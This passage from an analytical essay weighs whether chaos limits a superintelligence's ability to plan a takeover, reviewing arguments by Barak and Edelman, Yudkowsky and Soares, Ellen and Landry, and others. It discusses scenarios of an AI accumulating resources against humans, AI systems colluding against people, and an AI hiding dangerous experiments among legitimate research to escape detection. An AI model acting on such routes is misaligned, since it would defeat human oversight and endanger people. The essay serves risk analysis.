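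The essay sketches the reason in a diagram. The further in the future an event is, the more skill, data and computing power it takes to predict it as well as possible, until at some point the event becomes unpredictable. The best anyone can then do is use a simple rule of thumb, which takes limited skill.

The formula for growing errors gives the same pattern, in which the AI's advantage is large only at intermediate forecast lengths. Suppose a person measures a chaotic system with an error of 1%, and an AI measures it with an error of 0.1%. After one Lyapunov time, the errors are 2.7% and 0.27%, so both forecasts are still good. After 4.6 Lyapunov times, the person's error has reached 100%, but the AI's is only 10%. After 6.9, the AI's error has also reached 100%, and both forecasts are useless.

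Barak and Edelman also cite a study of Swedish men that used scores from the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
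| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than politicians and chief executives, whose decisions play out over longer periods. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

The data are also compatible with intelligence being very useful to a leader. In the table, the heads of large companies score higher than those of small ones. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies. They found that cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height all rose steadily with pay, though the correlations were fairly weak, and concluded that such traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

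Heninger and Johnson point out that leaders may also need other skills, such as charisma. If success depends equally on $n$ unrelated traits, and a company hires someone three standard deviations above average in the total, that person will typically be $3/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above average in each. With twelve traits, this is 0.87, about the score of the heads of large Swedish companies. Intelligence could then matter as much as any other trait, and an AI far ahead in it would still benefit.

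In the comments, Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest, and said that good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find. But he added that people might get the benefits of greater intelligence from short-term AI tools (Barak and Edelman's discussion on LessWrong).

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the essay misapplies chaos theory. An economy's wealth and technology can keep growing for centuries rather than just fluctuating around a fixed average, and an agent can plan to accumulate them without predicting the fluctuations. Barak replied that simple rules usually capture such long-term trends best, and that noise disrupts complicated strategies more easily. He may be right, but an AI could carry out a simple rule such as "acquire more computing power" much better than people could.

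### An agent only has to beat its rivals

Heninger and Johnson agree that intelligence helps less when a system is chaotic, but they doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and even in a chaotic system, finding the best rules of thumb can be difficult. They say the essay gives a reason to expect a smaller gap between people and AI, but not a gap close to zero.

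A small advantage can be enough if the agent can use it repeatedly. Suppose an AI and its human rivals share 40 units of some resource. They compete for one unit at a time until one side has everything. If the AI starts with $a$ units and wins each contest with probability $p$, its chance of ending up with everything is

$$P = \frac{1 - r^{a}}{1 - r^{40}}, \qquad r = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

An AI that starts with only five units and has a 55% chance of winning each contest will take everything 63% of the time, even if it never plans beyond the next contest. If both sides were equally likely to win each contest, it would take everything 12.5% of the time.

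If better tools let people reduce the AI's win rate to 51%, its chance of taking everything would fall to 23%. Real people could also refuse to compete, join forces or cut off the AI's supplies while it was still weak. Barak and Edelman recommend using short-term AI to monitor other AI systems and to make hacking harder, for example by writing software that is mathematically proven to be secure.

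But people would have to be able to trust these tools. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that if the best AI systems all had long-term goals and could achieve them by cooperating with each other, the contest would be between those systems and everyone else. The human chief executive's AI engineers might then side with the other AI systems.

### Does the argument from chaos prove too much?

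Some people use chaos to argue that AI could never take control of the world. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To carry out a plan, an agent has to predict the systems the plan depends on.
2. Many of those systems are chaotic, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long.
3. So no agent can plan well enough to take control of the world.

A common reply is that neither premise is specific to AI. If the argument worked, it would also show that humans could never have become the dominant species on a planet with chaotic weather. To rule out an AI takeover but not human success, the argument needs the further premise that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure that would help an agent gain power. That premise is hard to defend because it would suggest that human science and technology can advance little further. Its defenders would also have to rule out every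 way of avoiding or controlling chaotic systems.

The reply defeats the simple argument, but it doesn't show that a takeover would succeed. How much predictable structure is left to find differs from field to field. Weather forecasts may be able to reach only several days further ahead than they do now. In cell biology, the functions of many genes are still unclear even in the simplest bacteria, so a better reasoner could learn much more.

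Human success also took thousands of years of trial and error, most of it done openly. It shows that the world is predictable enough for agents who can fail and try again, but not that a secret plan could work the first time. Our ancestors displaced other large animals by hunting, farming and spreading, without planning to and usually with no idea of the long-term result. The human example is therefore better evidence that an AI could win by competing than that it could win with a long-range plan.

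### Technology that has to work the first time

An AI that wanted to act in secret would have a strong reason to avoid testing. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers how much testing it would need. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. They compare it to a shopper who spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, making the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast. Similarly, an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would still have to wait for its experiments.

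But they think a superintelligence could greatly reduce the wait. It could find the answer in existing data, devise a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. It could also combine several experiments into one and do the extra reasoning needed to separate their results. People already adapt this way when tests are expensive. Software engineers constantly try things out because programs are easy to fix, while the designers of space probes spend years getting everything right before launch.

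Another option Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is to skip the test and build something that works whichever guess is right. They say engineers did this with GPS satellites, programming one clock to follow Einstein's theory and another to ignore it.

This works well when one open question has a short list of possible answers. But suppose a new device depends on 20 separate facts, and for each one the design allows for possibilities that cover 95% of the probability. The chance that the design has allowed for the truth in all 20 cases is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The device will also fail if something nobody thought to list turns out to matter, like the two incompatible ingredients that spoiled the chemistry experiments by Google and Molecule.one.

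*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes a similar criticism, using the example of microscopic machines that copy themselves. Designers of a completely new kind of machine would have to learn how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. The essay argues that nobody yet knows enough about these interactions to design one that works on the first try, so even a superintelligence would need good laboratories and a series of prototypes. If so, governments might notice the work by monitoring laboratories and suppliers of specialised equipment.

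An AI could reduce the need for testing by choosing designs that are easy to predict. Engineers can calculate the path of a train much more accurately than that of a falling leaf, because rails keep small disturbances from growing. Choosing predictable designs helps less when the technology has to work inside something the AI didn't design, such as a human body or an ecosystem.

If companies let AI systems run their research, an AI might not need to avoid laboratories, because it could test a dangerous technology among thousands of legitimate experiments. To detect such a test, people would need to understand what each experiment was for, which could be much harder than noticing that a laboratory existed.

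General arguments about intelligence are unlikely to settle how much testing a superintelligence would need. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI (such as how many copies are running and what equipment they control), and then estimate how long the technology would take to develop. Such an estimate could separate the experiments that careful thought would replace from those that would still have to run at the speed of the natural processes being studied.

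### Harm that the AI did not foresee

Limits on prediction can also make AI more dangerous. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an essay on whether an AI with good goals would stay safe, argues that even a superintelligence's actions would have unintended consequences, because its sensors would pick up only part of what was happening, its machines would not do exactly what it intended, and its models would have to simplify the world. These errors would matter more when the AI's actions affected the whole planet. Some would average out, but others would keep growing in chaotic systems.

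One might object that a superintelligence would know the limits of its own foresight. It could try things on a small scale first, prefer actions it can undo and keep large safety margins. Engineers already run complicated systems, such as airliners, with very low failure rates, and a more intelligent agent should be better at this.

Caution would make each action safer, but a cautious agent that acts often could still do more damage than a careless one that acts rarely. Suppose people take ten large, irreversible actions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The yearly risk is about 0.1%. If an AI cuts the chance per action to 1 in 100,000 but takes 1,000 such actions a year, the yearly risk is about 1%. These figures are invented, but Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to worry about the number of actions. It predicts that AI will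 speed up change so much that, by default, society will not have time for slow trial and error. An AI competing with other AIs might not have time for it either.

An agent can also be wrong about how uncertain it is, like the forecaster who had a slightly wrong rule for the fish pond. An AI with a similar fault in its model might skip a test because it was confident of the answer.

Finally, an AI might deal with an unpredictable world by making it simpler. Heninger and Johnson suggest that any planner is biased towards reducing chaos, because plans work better when the world is predictable. They compare this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than ones that grew without a plan. For example, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easier to measure and manage. The first crop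 grew well, but later ones often did not. An AI that treated people or ecosystems as a source of unpredictability might simplify them in a similar way, on a much larger scale. It would have less reason to do this if its goals included preserving the variety that made the world hard to predict.

### Could any system foresee enough to stay safe?

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that no superintelligence could foresee and correct enough of its own effects to stay safe, even if it started with good goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit, summarises their reasoning. A superintelligence that maintained itself would consist of a huge number of parts, including programs, chips, robots and factories, which it would constantly repair, upgrade and copy. Since it couldn't foresee everything these changes would do, some parts would promote their own survival and growth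 more than it intended. Those parts would become more common, as in evolution. Ellen and Landry claim that preventing this would take more control than any system could have.

Ellen adds in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that machines and people need different conditions. For instance, making computer chips involves melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C, while finished chips run best at very low temperatures. As the machinery spread, it would gradually change the planet toward the conditions it needs. Landry estimates that this would cause extinction in less than 500 years.

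The whole argument depends on the claim about control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves the proof of this claim outside its scope. When a reader asked where to find the proof, a defender of the argument replied that people would first have to spend much more time understanding the reasoning.

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* objects that computers can copy and check information far more reliably than living things can. An AI could run many copies of itself that regularly checked one another and switched off any that had changed. If each check compared a 256-bit code calculated from the whole program, a random change would have about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of leaving the code the same. With a trillion such changes every second for a billion years, the chance that any would go undetected is less than 1 in $10^{48}$.

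Ellen replies that this protects a fixed program, but a system that keeps learning has no fixed original to compare itself with. No simple code can show whether a whole automated economy is drifting in a harmful direction. Checks can make the problem worse, because harmful changes that escape detection are the ones that survive and spread.

This difficulty doesn't prove that control must fail. Animals face a similar problem with cancer, in which cells that multiply too much outcompete their neighbours. Elephants have many times more cells than people, yet they seem less likely to die of cancer, partly because they have extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. So a larger system doesn't always lose control of its parts. A superintelligence could also limit which parts were allowed to learn or copy themselves.

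A critic in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen's longer essay on the subject, says the argument shows at most that control is impossible in practice, not that it is logically impossible. Ellen answers that practical impossibility would be enough to justify restricting AI development. That is reasonable, but so far Ellen and Landry have shown only that control could be very difficult. Their conclusion is also a long-range forecast about an extremely complicated system. It could be right even if nobody can predict the details, just as biologists can predict that bacteria exposed to an antibiotic will probably evolve resistance. But biologists base that prediction on many observed cases, and no one has yet observed a self-maintaining machine economy.
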